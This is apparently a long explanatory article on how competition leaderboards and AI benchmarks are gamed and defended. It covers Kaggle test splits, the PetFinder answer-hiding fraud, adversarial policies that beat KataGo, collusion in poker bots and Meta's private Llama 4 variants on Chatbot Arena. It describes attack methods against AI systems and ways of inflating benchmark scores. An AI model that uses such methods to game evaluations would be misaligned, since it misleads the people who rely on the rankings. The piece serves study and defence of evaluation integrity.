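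### Kaggle's public and private test data

Kaggle, which also runs competitions between game-playing programs, protects its final rankings by splitting the test data into a public part and a private part. In the standard format, competitors receive the test examples without labels and submit predictions for all of them, without knowing which examples belong to which part. Kaggle scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score while the competition is running. The private score decides the winner.

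An attacker who climbs the public leaderboard by submitting random answers gains nothing on the private part, because they never receive private scores to learn from. The public leaderboard can still be wrong, which may discourage honest teams or lead them to choose the wrong model. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, competitors can make a limited number of submissions a day and select two for the final ranking. If they do not choose, Kaggle takes the two with the best public scores.

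The private split stops submitters from learning from the final scores, but extra accounts would weaken this protection too, because each allows two more final submissions, and so two more chances of a lucky score. Suppose the private part has 10,000 labels and several equally good models are about 80% accurate. On average, the higher of two scores would be about 0.2 percentage points too high. The highest of 60, from 30 accounts, would be up to 0.9 points too high, although less if the models make similar mistakes.

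Kaggle therefore allows only one account per participant and bans the private sharing of code or data between teams, according to the rules that HeroX reproduces for a competition run by the trading firm Optiver. Participants can share code if they post it on the forums for everyone. Without the sharing rule, two friends could enter as separate teams, work together and make twice as many submissions.

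Other platforms have nearly the same rules. DrivenData's *Code submission format* adds that any attempt to get around the submission limit leads to disqualification. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* also prevent people from collecting submissions separately and merging later, because the members of a new team must not have used more than one team's allowance between them. Zindi separately announced that it reviews the top 20 solutions in every competition and can ask any participant for code, which they must supply within 24 hours.

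Code reviews may catch copied work, but it is easy to disguise. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a notebook that makes a different-looking clone of another person's shared entry to a Kaggle competition. The entry is a LoRA adapter, a set of additional weights that modifies a language model. The notebook adds random noise to all 12,010 of the adapter's weight tensors (arrays of numbers) and repackages the result. Anyone could repeat this to make many entries that appear independent. Patel did not submit the altered adapter or measure its score, so the paper documents a method but not a successful fraud.

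### How much overfitting happens in practice

The random-answer attack works under ordinary scoring, but most competitors do not seem to use anything like it. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Hardt, who had helped design the Ladder, was a co-author. Overfitting to the public data would have raised competitors' public scores more than their private ones.

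This rarely happened. The researchers focused on the 34 competitions that measured plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. Some gaps were larger among the best tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be greatest, but they were only about one percentage point in the most popular competitions. One competition received 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public labels. If the labels were yes-or-no and a single attacker had controlled all the submissions, the attack could have gained about 12 points. The actual scores showed almost no sign of overfitting.

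Five of the accuracy competitions had clearly larger gaps, but each had an unusual test set. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

A stricter statistical test did find more large gaps than chance should produce, especially among the best submissions. The researchers note that the test assumes the submissions are unrelated, but many competitors use the same software. Also, with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. They conclude that some overfitting may have occurred but that it was too small to matter much.

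Blum and Hardt had already offered the explanation that competitors are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one.

Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limits on reusing test data make results more reliable. Their evidence does not settle this, because Kaggle already limited submissions and banned multiple accounts. Competitors also had little reason to attack the public score, since the private score decided the prizes. The study shows that ordinary work under those rules caused little overfitting, but not what would have happened without them. It also compared scores instead of ranks, and at the top of a crowded leaderboard a fraction of a point can change who wins.

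### Small test sets for AI models

Many recent competitions have far fewer than 10,000 test examples, partly because running an AI agent on a task takes much longer than checking a label. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a competition for coding agents that allows one submission a day and has 58 tasks on its public leaderboard. The same agent's score varies between submissions, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. The best of 30 daily submissions of an unchanged agent would therefore score about 3 tasks, or 5 percentage points, above the agent's average. A one-a-day limit doesn't prevent this if the leaderboard keeps each team's best score, as Kaggle's public leaderboards do, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025).

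In a 2025 challenge for industrial AI agents, two entries with high public planning scores did 18 and 26 points worse on the private scenarios. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) attributes such drops to changes that suppressed particular errors in the public scenarios but did not help with the private ones. The highest public score was 72.73%, which matches 8 correct answers out of 11. If there were only 11 public scenarios, 18 points amounted to two of them, so luck could also explain much of the drop.

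The competition in which Patel found the altered adapter had 4,355 teams and about 500 test problems. His best private score, 86.0%, came from a submission that scored 84.4% in public, so he would not have selected it by its public score. His reference adapter scored 85.6% in public and 83.2% in private. Patel attributes this drop to overfitting, but if the public and private parts of the test had 250 problems each, chance alone would typically make a model's two scores differ by about 3 points.

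Reusing a small test set for years makes the problem worse, even if the set stays private. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### The PetFinder fraud

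A private split offers no protection if a competitor gets the answers elsewhere. In 2019, a Kaggle competition for the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my asked entrants to predict how quickly animals would be adopted. A team of three called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle, and hidden them in its code.

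The program replaced its prediction with the real answer for about one pet in ten, which kept the result believable. The team had spread the decoding over many layers of functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict". Nobody noticed until nine months after the competition, when Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning programs. He calculated that without the stolen answers, the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come around 100th.

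Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which does not fit the rest of its account. The competition scored entries by the size of their errors compared with chance, so correcting a random tenth of the predictions should have raised a score of 0.43 to only about 0.48. A small increase would also fit better with the founder's remark that the team had kept its score "realistic" by using only some of the answers.

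Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, whom it considered mainly responsible. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. Pleskov apologised and said he intended to return the prize money. He said he had wanted to top Kaggle's ranking of competitors, not to make money. Minixhofer argued that Kaggle should require winners to publish their code. The rules required an open-source licence but did not require anyone to publish the code.

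### Testing on data that does not exist yet

Kaggle now withholds the test data in many competitions. Competitors submit programs instead of predictions, and Kaggle runs them on the hidden examples (*The Kaggle Book*, Packt). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) adds that the programs can run without network access, so they can't send the data out. This would not have stopped BestPetting, whose program already contained the answers.

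Sculley and colleagues, who all worked at Kaggle, were surprised by how little overfitting Roelofs and colleagues had found. They now consider leakage a more serious problem than overfitting. Leakage is any route by which a model can use information it should not have. Most of their examples are organisers' mistakes. In a competition to find signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could predict the answers from the timestamps. In another, on earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues have an interest in promoting Kaggle's competitions, but here they are admitting failures on their own platform.

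The most reliable protection they describe is to collect the answers after the deadline. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a competition for programs that fix software bugs, freeze the entries for three months and then test them on bugs reported in the meantime. In a 2023 competition to predict what proteins do, 1,625 teams submitted predictions for proteins whose functions were still unknown, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published laboratory results. If PetFinder.my had scored entries only on pets listed after the deadline, BestPetting would have had no answers to steal, but the organisers could not have awarded the prize until those pets found homes.

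## Programs tuned to beat particular opponents in Go, poker and game ladders

Many of the programs that compete at games are public, so a submitter can run a copy of a rival and practise against it until they find a weakness. In 2022, researchers did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They beat it almost every time with a program that loses to ordinary amateurs.

### The attack on KataGo

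In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it can search possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits" to positions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, their term for the attacking program, against frozen copies of KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and read its output, but they didn't use its internal weights. The training worked like this:

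1. The adversary began with random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program trained by self-play assumes that its opponent would play as it would.
3. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

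The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary tricked KataGo into passing while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

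A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. The adversary sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version, the adversary won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

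The adversary did badly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. The team also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS, where it finished over 2,300 games ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much.

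The trick works against other programs better than the adversary does. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that top professionals almost never beat. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap by hand. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous handicap.

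### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after more training against the repaired versions, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

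Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each of the resulting programs.

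| Defended program | New attack | Search by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offering stones ("gift attack") | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

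The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 ring attack won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. Another attack on the nine-round program won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking a known attack took little computing power, but finding new ones to train on took 18 times as much as the defensive training did. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, but nobody had one when they wrote.

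The weakness hardly shows in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone handicap to compete with KataGo. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points and reports that Shin had five hours per game and KataGo 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강성전, 2026).

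A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by pretending to be bad at the game, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes the remark. His claim fits what the expert on Wang's team did in 2022, though it is not a controlled test.

### How pairings decide the ratings in a cycle

KataGo beats amateurs, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Because these results form a cycle, one rating per player cannot describe all three.

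Cycles also occur when nobody is aiming for them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The researchers predicted all three correctly by giving each program two extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle, but a leaderboard still has to put the programs in one order.

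In a cycle, that order depends heavily on who plays whom. Suppose a top program beats ordinary programs in 90% of games, a specialist beats the top program in 90%, and ordinary programs beat the specialist in 90%. The ordinary programs are all equally strong, and their rating is fixed at 0. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to different numbers of games gives these ratings in Elo points:

| Top v. ordinary | Specialist v. ordinary | Specialist v. top | Top program's rating | Specialist's rating |
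|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 games | 1,000 games | none | +382 | −382 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | +257 | −257 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | +257 | +515 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −515 | −257 |

The win rates are the same in every row. The second row is a round robin with ten ordinary programs, in which every pair plays 100 games. There, the specialist lowers the top program's rating by 125 points but stays near the bottom. In the fourth row, the specialist plays the top program ten times as often as it plays ordinary ones and finishes first. A submitter who can choose opponents could arrange this without losing any games on purpose.

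The last row shows a round robin with one ordinary program and ten clones of the specialist. The ordinary program now comes first, and the top program comes last even though it beats the ordinary program nine times out of ten. The owner of an ordinary program could therefore gain more by entering several specialists against the leader than by improving the program.

### Two ways to score a poker tournament

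Poker players can win or lose by different amounts, so organisers have to decide whether large winnings from a weak player should make up for small losses to strong ones. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which grew out of a 2006 event hosted by the University of Alberta, ranked players both ways and gave separate prizes for each.

Under the total bankroll rule, a program's score is its average winnings per hand against the whole field. Under the instant runoff rule, the organisers start with the same averages, remove the program with the lowest, recalculate the rest without it, and repeat until one program is left. Each program's runoff score in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, an organiser's announcement, is therefore its average against higher-rated opponents only. The 2008 runoff used wins and losses instead of amounts won, according to *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*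 (2008).

The rules can be compared on real data from 2006. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, report a tournament of two-player matches among four programs, with 40,000 hands for each pair. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards twice with the seats swapped. They also reset the programs after every 1,000 hands, which limited how much a program could learn about its opponent. The results included a cycle in which Monash beat Teddy, Teddy beat BluffBot, and BluffBot beat Monash.

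The competition did not use the runoff that year, but applying it to the published results gives these averages, in small bets per hand (a small bet is the basic betting unit):

| Program | Full field | Without Teddy | Without Teddy and Monash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| BluffBot | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Monash | −0.03 | −0.62 | out |
| Teddy | −0.46 | out | out |

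The programs finish in the same order under both rules, but Monash almost broke even in the full field only because it won 1.17 small bets per hand from Teddy, more than the 0.75 a player would lose by folding every hand. Total bankroll rewards programs that find and exploit weak opponents like Teddy. The runoff removes those opponents first, so it rewards programs that can compete with the strongest ones.

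A helper can also distort total bankroll more easily. With the usual cap of four bets in each of the four betting rounds, a player can lose 22 small bets in one hand by raising to the end and then folding. If Teddy had done this for Monash in about one hand in 16, Monash would have finished ahead of Hyperborean. The runoff would have eliminated Teddy first and removed those winnings from the calculation.

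A helper can still affect the result of a runoff if it survives long enough, as helpers sometimes did when organisers removed the weakest programs from Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. It can also help its partner by taking chips from a particular rival. If the rival then has the lowest average in an early round, it is eliminated before the final, where it might have beaten the partner.

Poker entrants adapted to the scoring rules. In 2010, the University of Alberta's poker research group entered separate versions of Hyperborean for the two divisions of two-player limit poker (CPRG, 2010). They came second in total bankroll and third in the runoff, and different programs won the two divisions. Two years later, Hyperborean won the runoff in two-player no-limit poker without losing a match, but Little.Rock won total bankroll by taking many chips from weaker entries. The Alberta team said in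 IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* that their program was not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

### Detecting collusion from the way programs play

In poker with three or more players, two can cooperate against the rest. For example, if one always reraises after the other raises, they can push a third player into folding. Each move is legal, so organisers can only look for suspicious combinations of moves.

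Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, proposed a method that doesn't need a list of known tricks. A computer estimates how much each player can expect to win before and after every action. The change shows how much the action helped or hurt each player. Adding up the changes over a game gives a table such as this one from their paper:

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions |
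|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +2 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 |

Each pair gets two scores. The total impact score is the sum of the two players' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B this is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score compares how each player treated the other with how each treated outsiders. A helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20, so the pair scores 33. The other two pairs have negative scores.

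To test the method, Mazrooei and colleagues created 14 programs, including a strong pair and a weak pair of colluders, and had every trio play a million hands of a shortened form of poker. Each colluder valued its partner's winnings at 90% of its own. With one way of estimating expected winnings, the two colluding pairs ranked first and second of all 91 pairs by total impact score. The weak colluders had lost money overall, so a search for suspiciously large winnings would have missed them.

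The method also flagged innocent programs. The researchers had included some that always favoured whoever sat to their left or right, to imitate poor players who help others by accident. The marginal impact score ranked two of these as more suspicious than both pairs of colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to decide whom to investigate, not as proof. They simulated colluders because they knew of no suitable records of human games in which the colluders had been identified.

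In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) measured how much one player's actions reveal about another's. They found that this measure indicated collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and extended it to poker.

None of this would catch Teddy in the example above. In a two-player game, anything one player gives away goes to the other, so there is no outsider to compare with. An investigator would have to compare how a program plays in different matches, as Slany and Kienreich did with the suspected helpers in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

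### StarCraft and Kaggle ladders

Poker organisers reset the programs in 2006 so that they could not carry information from one match to the next. The best-known competition for programs that play the strategy game StarCraft allows them to do so. It has run every year since 2010 alongside AIIDE, a conference on AI in games. Every program plays every other many times, and the one with the highest share of wins comes first. A program is given its opponent's name at the start of a game and can save files for later rounds, so it might record that an early attack worked against a particular rival and try it again. Authors can also prepare before the tournament, because the organisers publish the source code of past entries. UAlbertaBot, a long-running entry, has a settings file in which its author can assign a strategy to a named opponent.

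Kaggle's game competitions use a continuous ladder. Each submitted program first plays a trial game against copies of itself and then joins the pool, typically with a rating of 600 and a large uncertainty. Kaggle mostly pairs programs with similar ratings. A win raises a program's rating more if the result was surprising or the rating is still uncertain, but the margin of victory doesn't count. Teams can usually submit several programs a day, but Kaggle keeps only the latest few active. Games continue for a while after the deadline so that the ratings can settle.

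Pairing by rating makes it harder for a specialist to hurt the leader. The specialist in the earlier example would lose to ordinary programs, drop down the ladder and rarely meet the top program. Pairing by rating also limits helpers, since a program has to be good enough to meet the leader before it can lose to it. In four-player games, such as Kaggle's Halite and Hungry Geese, a helper can also attack its partner's rivals.

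Kaggle Game Arena, which Kaggle and Google DeepMind started in August 2025, compares general-purpose language models. Its opening event was an eight-model chess knockout, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Knockouts are a poor way to rank players whose results form a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, whichever player goes straight to the final wins. Game Arena bases its lasting rankings on many games between every pair of models.

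The organisers of Kaggle's Game Arena choose the models and run them all through the same software, so an outsider can't add ten clones or a helper. This moves the risk from the submitters to the operator. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose Gemini models take part. Game Arena has since added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden teams in which players have to cooperate with some opponents and deceive others. Collusion would be difficult even to define in Werewolf.

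There is no well-known documented case of collusion in the StarCraft competition, Kaggle's game ladders or Game Arena. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because small amounts of help are hard to detect and it is unclear whether anyone has searched the match records for it.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Another response is to calculate ratings so that extra copies and weak opponents don't affect the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called Nash averaging, based on a game between two imaginary players. Each player chooses a program, or a random mixture of programs, and the two choices play each other. An equilibrium is a mixture that no other choice can beat on average. The method rates every program by how well it does against this mixture instead of against the whole field.

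In the researchers' example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with about a 99% chance. They express this as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning, which here is 4.6 for the favourite and −4.6 for the other side. Then they add a copy of C:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C1 | Against C2 | Ordinary average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
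| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | +1.15 | 0 |
| C1 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra copy of C moves B into first place in the ordinary average because B now beats two opponents. The equilibrium mixture gives A and B a third of the weight each and splits the remaining third between the copies of C. A's Nash average is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6, or 0, as it was before. More than one mixture can be an equilibrium here, so the method takes the most even one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that the most even equilibrium is unique.

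Like the poker runoff, Nash averaging ignores a helper that loses to everyone, because no equilibrium would include it. But it gives a specialist more power than Bradley-Terry does. Under Bradley-Terry, the specialist in the earlier round robin with ten ordinary programs reduced the top program's lead from 382 points to 257. If the ordinary programs are identical, Nash averaging counts them as one, which leaves a three-way cycle, and gives everyone the same rating. Similarly, KataGo, its adversary and an amateur who beats the adversary would all have the same rating. Equal ratings may fairly describe who can beat whom, but they don't help someone looking for a strong Go program.

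The ratings can also jump after a tiny change in results. In another of the researchers' examples, three programs stay tied as the results gradually shift in favour of the first, until a tiny further shift drops the second from a tie for first to 1.5 below the leader, which corresponds to about an 18% chance of beating it. Near such a point, a few arranged games could change the ranking drastically. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the jumps. They also object that the result is only as good as the collection of programs and tasks, that the user can't choose what should count, and that the method assumes an adversary who always picks the hardest test.

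Arenas with human voters need a further step, because each result depends on a prompt as well as two models. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe this as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt and scores when the prompt separates the models. A "king" picks a model and scores when that model's answer is better, while a "rebel" picks a model to oppose it and is penalized for picking the same one. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other two players keep their equilibrium strategies.

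In an initial simulation, developers kept adding whichever model would get the highest Elo rating. Across 32 runs, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts. Adding prompts that separated the models well made this specialisation worse. With equilibrium ratings instead of Elo, the models kept a wider range of skills.

Games with more than two players can have many equilibria, and the usual method of choosing between them is sensitive to clones. If there is one copy of entry A and four of entry B, the method starts with 80% of the weight on B, instead of the 50% B would have without the extra copies. Liu and colleagues replace this method with a measure that treats similar entries as partly the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to extend Nash averaging to more players did not guarantee protection against clones.

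Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on real models, but with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge instead of people. They warn that Gemini may prefer its own answers and that nobody should read the results as an objective ranking. A better way to combine judgments cannot correct for a biased judge or for models tuned to what human voters like. Choosing different rewards for the king, the rebel or the prompt player in the three-player game could also produce a different ranking from the same votes.

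### When adapting to an opponent is a skill

Taking money from weak players is a large part of being good at poker, so a rule that ignores it would leave out an important skill. Little.Rock deserved its prize in a division that measured this skill. The KataGo adversary was also valuable because it exposed a weakness that years of public use had not revealed, but its rating would not predict how it would do against any other opponent.

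A reasonable test is whether the ability works on opponents the submitter has never seen. A StarCraft program that tries several openings, notices which one works and repeats it can do this against any opponent, whereas a list of counter-strategies for last year's entrants doesn't work on new ones. Organisers could tell the two apart by adding a few secret programs to the field, much as Kaggle uses hidden test data, and by withholding opponents' names so that programs have to adapt to how their opponents play.

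Organisers could also publish the result of every pairing beside the overall rating, as the 2006 poker organisers did. Readers would then see that the best program loses to a specialist, without having to accept that the specialist is better. Reporting how a program would do against the opponent best able to beat it is much harder. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calculates this from a table of pairwise results, but such a table covers only opponents that already exist. For KataGo, somebody first had to build the adversary, which took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about six years.

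## Private variants and Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A submitter can tune a system to please a competition's judges as well as to beat its opponents. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 language model that it had tuned to please voters. The released version came 32nd.

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, it attributed the arena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" and explained in a note under a chart that it had optimised this version for conversation. On the arena, this version's name ended in "Experimental". But it was easy to assume that the score belonged to the model anyone could download.

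Users soon noticed that the two versions wrote very differently. The one on the arena gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. According to Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in criticising public votes, it responded to the question "what time is it?" with several options, bullet points, bold text and emojis, but no answer. A language model without a clock can't know the time, but it could have said so in one sentence.

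LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. It released more than 2,000 battle results for people to inspect and added the downloadable version to the arena, where it scored well over 100 points lower. It wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to update its rules. LMArena was partly responsible because it had listed a model that was not publicly available, although it later wrote that it had always published results only for models that were. It had probably expected Meta to release the same version.

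Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to published tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, called this "simply not true", according to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark is consistent with what happened on the arena but does not support the accusation about test answers.

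### Counting the private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. They collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. If a model consistently named the same company, they attributed it to that company.

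The researchers found 10 private variants from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images, bringing its total to 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong developer, but the arena did not dispute them in its detailed reply. The period also happened to include Meta's launch, and other labs may test just as heavily before their own launches.

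Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that enters its models in the arena. They disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that the arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than competing models.

### Luck, quality and taste

A lab that tests N variants and releases the one with the highest score is using best-of-N selection. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants, and each receives about 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents, which gives each private score a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen variant looks about 20 points stronger than it is.

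| Variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

The first few extra variants add the most to the overstatement. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of about three variants at a time, which would reduce the overstatement in this example to 8 points.

Votes cast after the release reduce the overstatement further, because the luck that helped the variant get chosen doesn't carry over to them. If the arena adds 2,000 of these votes to the 1,200 from the test, the average overstatement falls from 20 points to 7.5, and if it discards the test votes, the average overstatement disappears.

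In practice, variants also differ in quality, so the lab gains by finding a better one. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of d points and each score has a standard error of s. If both are normally distributed, luck makes up this share of the best variant's apparent lead over the average variant:

s² / (s² + d²)

If d is 20 and s is 10, the highest of 27 scores is about 45 points above the average variant's strength. About 36 of those points come from the top-scoring variant being stronger than average, and 9 come from luck.

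"Real" here means only that arena voters prefer the variant. They may prefer it for its more accurate answers or its friendlier tone, and more votes can't show which. A gain from tuning to voters' taste therefore remains no matter how many new votes are collected. Such tuning probably explains most of the difference between the two versions of Maverick, since luck could account for only about 20 of the more than 100 points.

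Singh and colleagues tried selection themselves by submitting two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck. They also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, which ended up 17 points apart.

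### Who receives the arena's data

Private variants also give their developers more data. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer sees every prompt that arena users send to it. Other developers had to rely on public data or ask the arena for a sample of up to 20%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Two models answer each prompt, so two companies can receive the same prompt.

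The arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka. These rates come from the 5,800 battles the researchers collected, or roughly 65 a day if they collected them evenly. With so few battles a day, the highest daily rate is likely to be too high, because choosing the highest of many noisy results favors those raised by chance, as with the best of 27 scores.

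To measure the effect of training on arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters three times, each time on about 166,000 examples but with a different share from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

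| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Same result in Elo points | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. Training on arena conversations clearly helped the model score better on other arena prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, but it didn't improve the model's general knowledge. A leading lab would probably gain less, because it can already train on many conversations with its own users.

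Repeated prompts may explain part of the gain. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. LMArena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, and the filter removes about 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The filter makes preparing answers to the most common questions less useful, but a lab can still learn what kinds of questions arena users like to ask. For example, dozens of questions in one released set of 33,000 conversations mentioned Star Trek, while none mentioned Chaucer.

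### Models that disappeared

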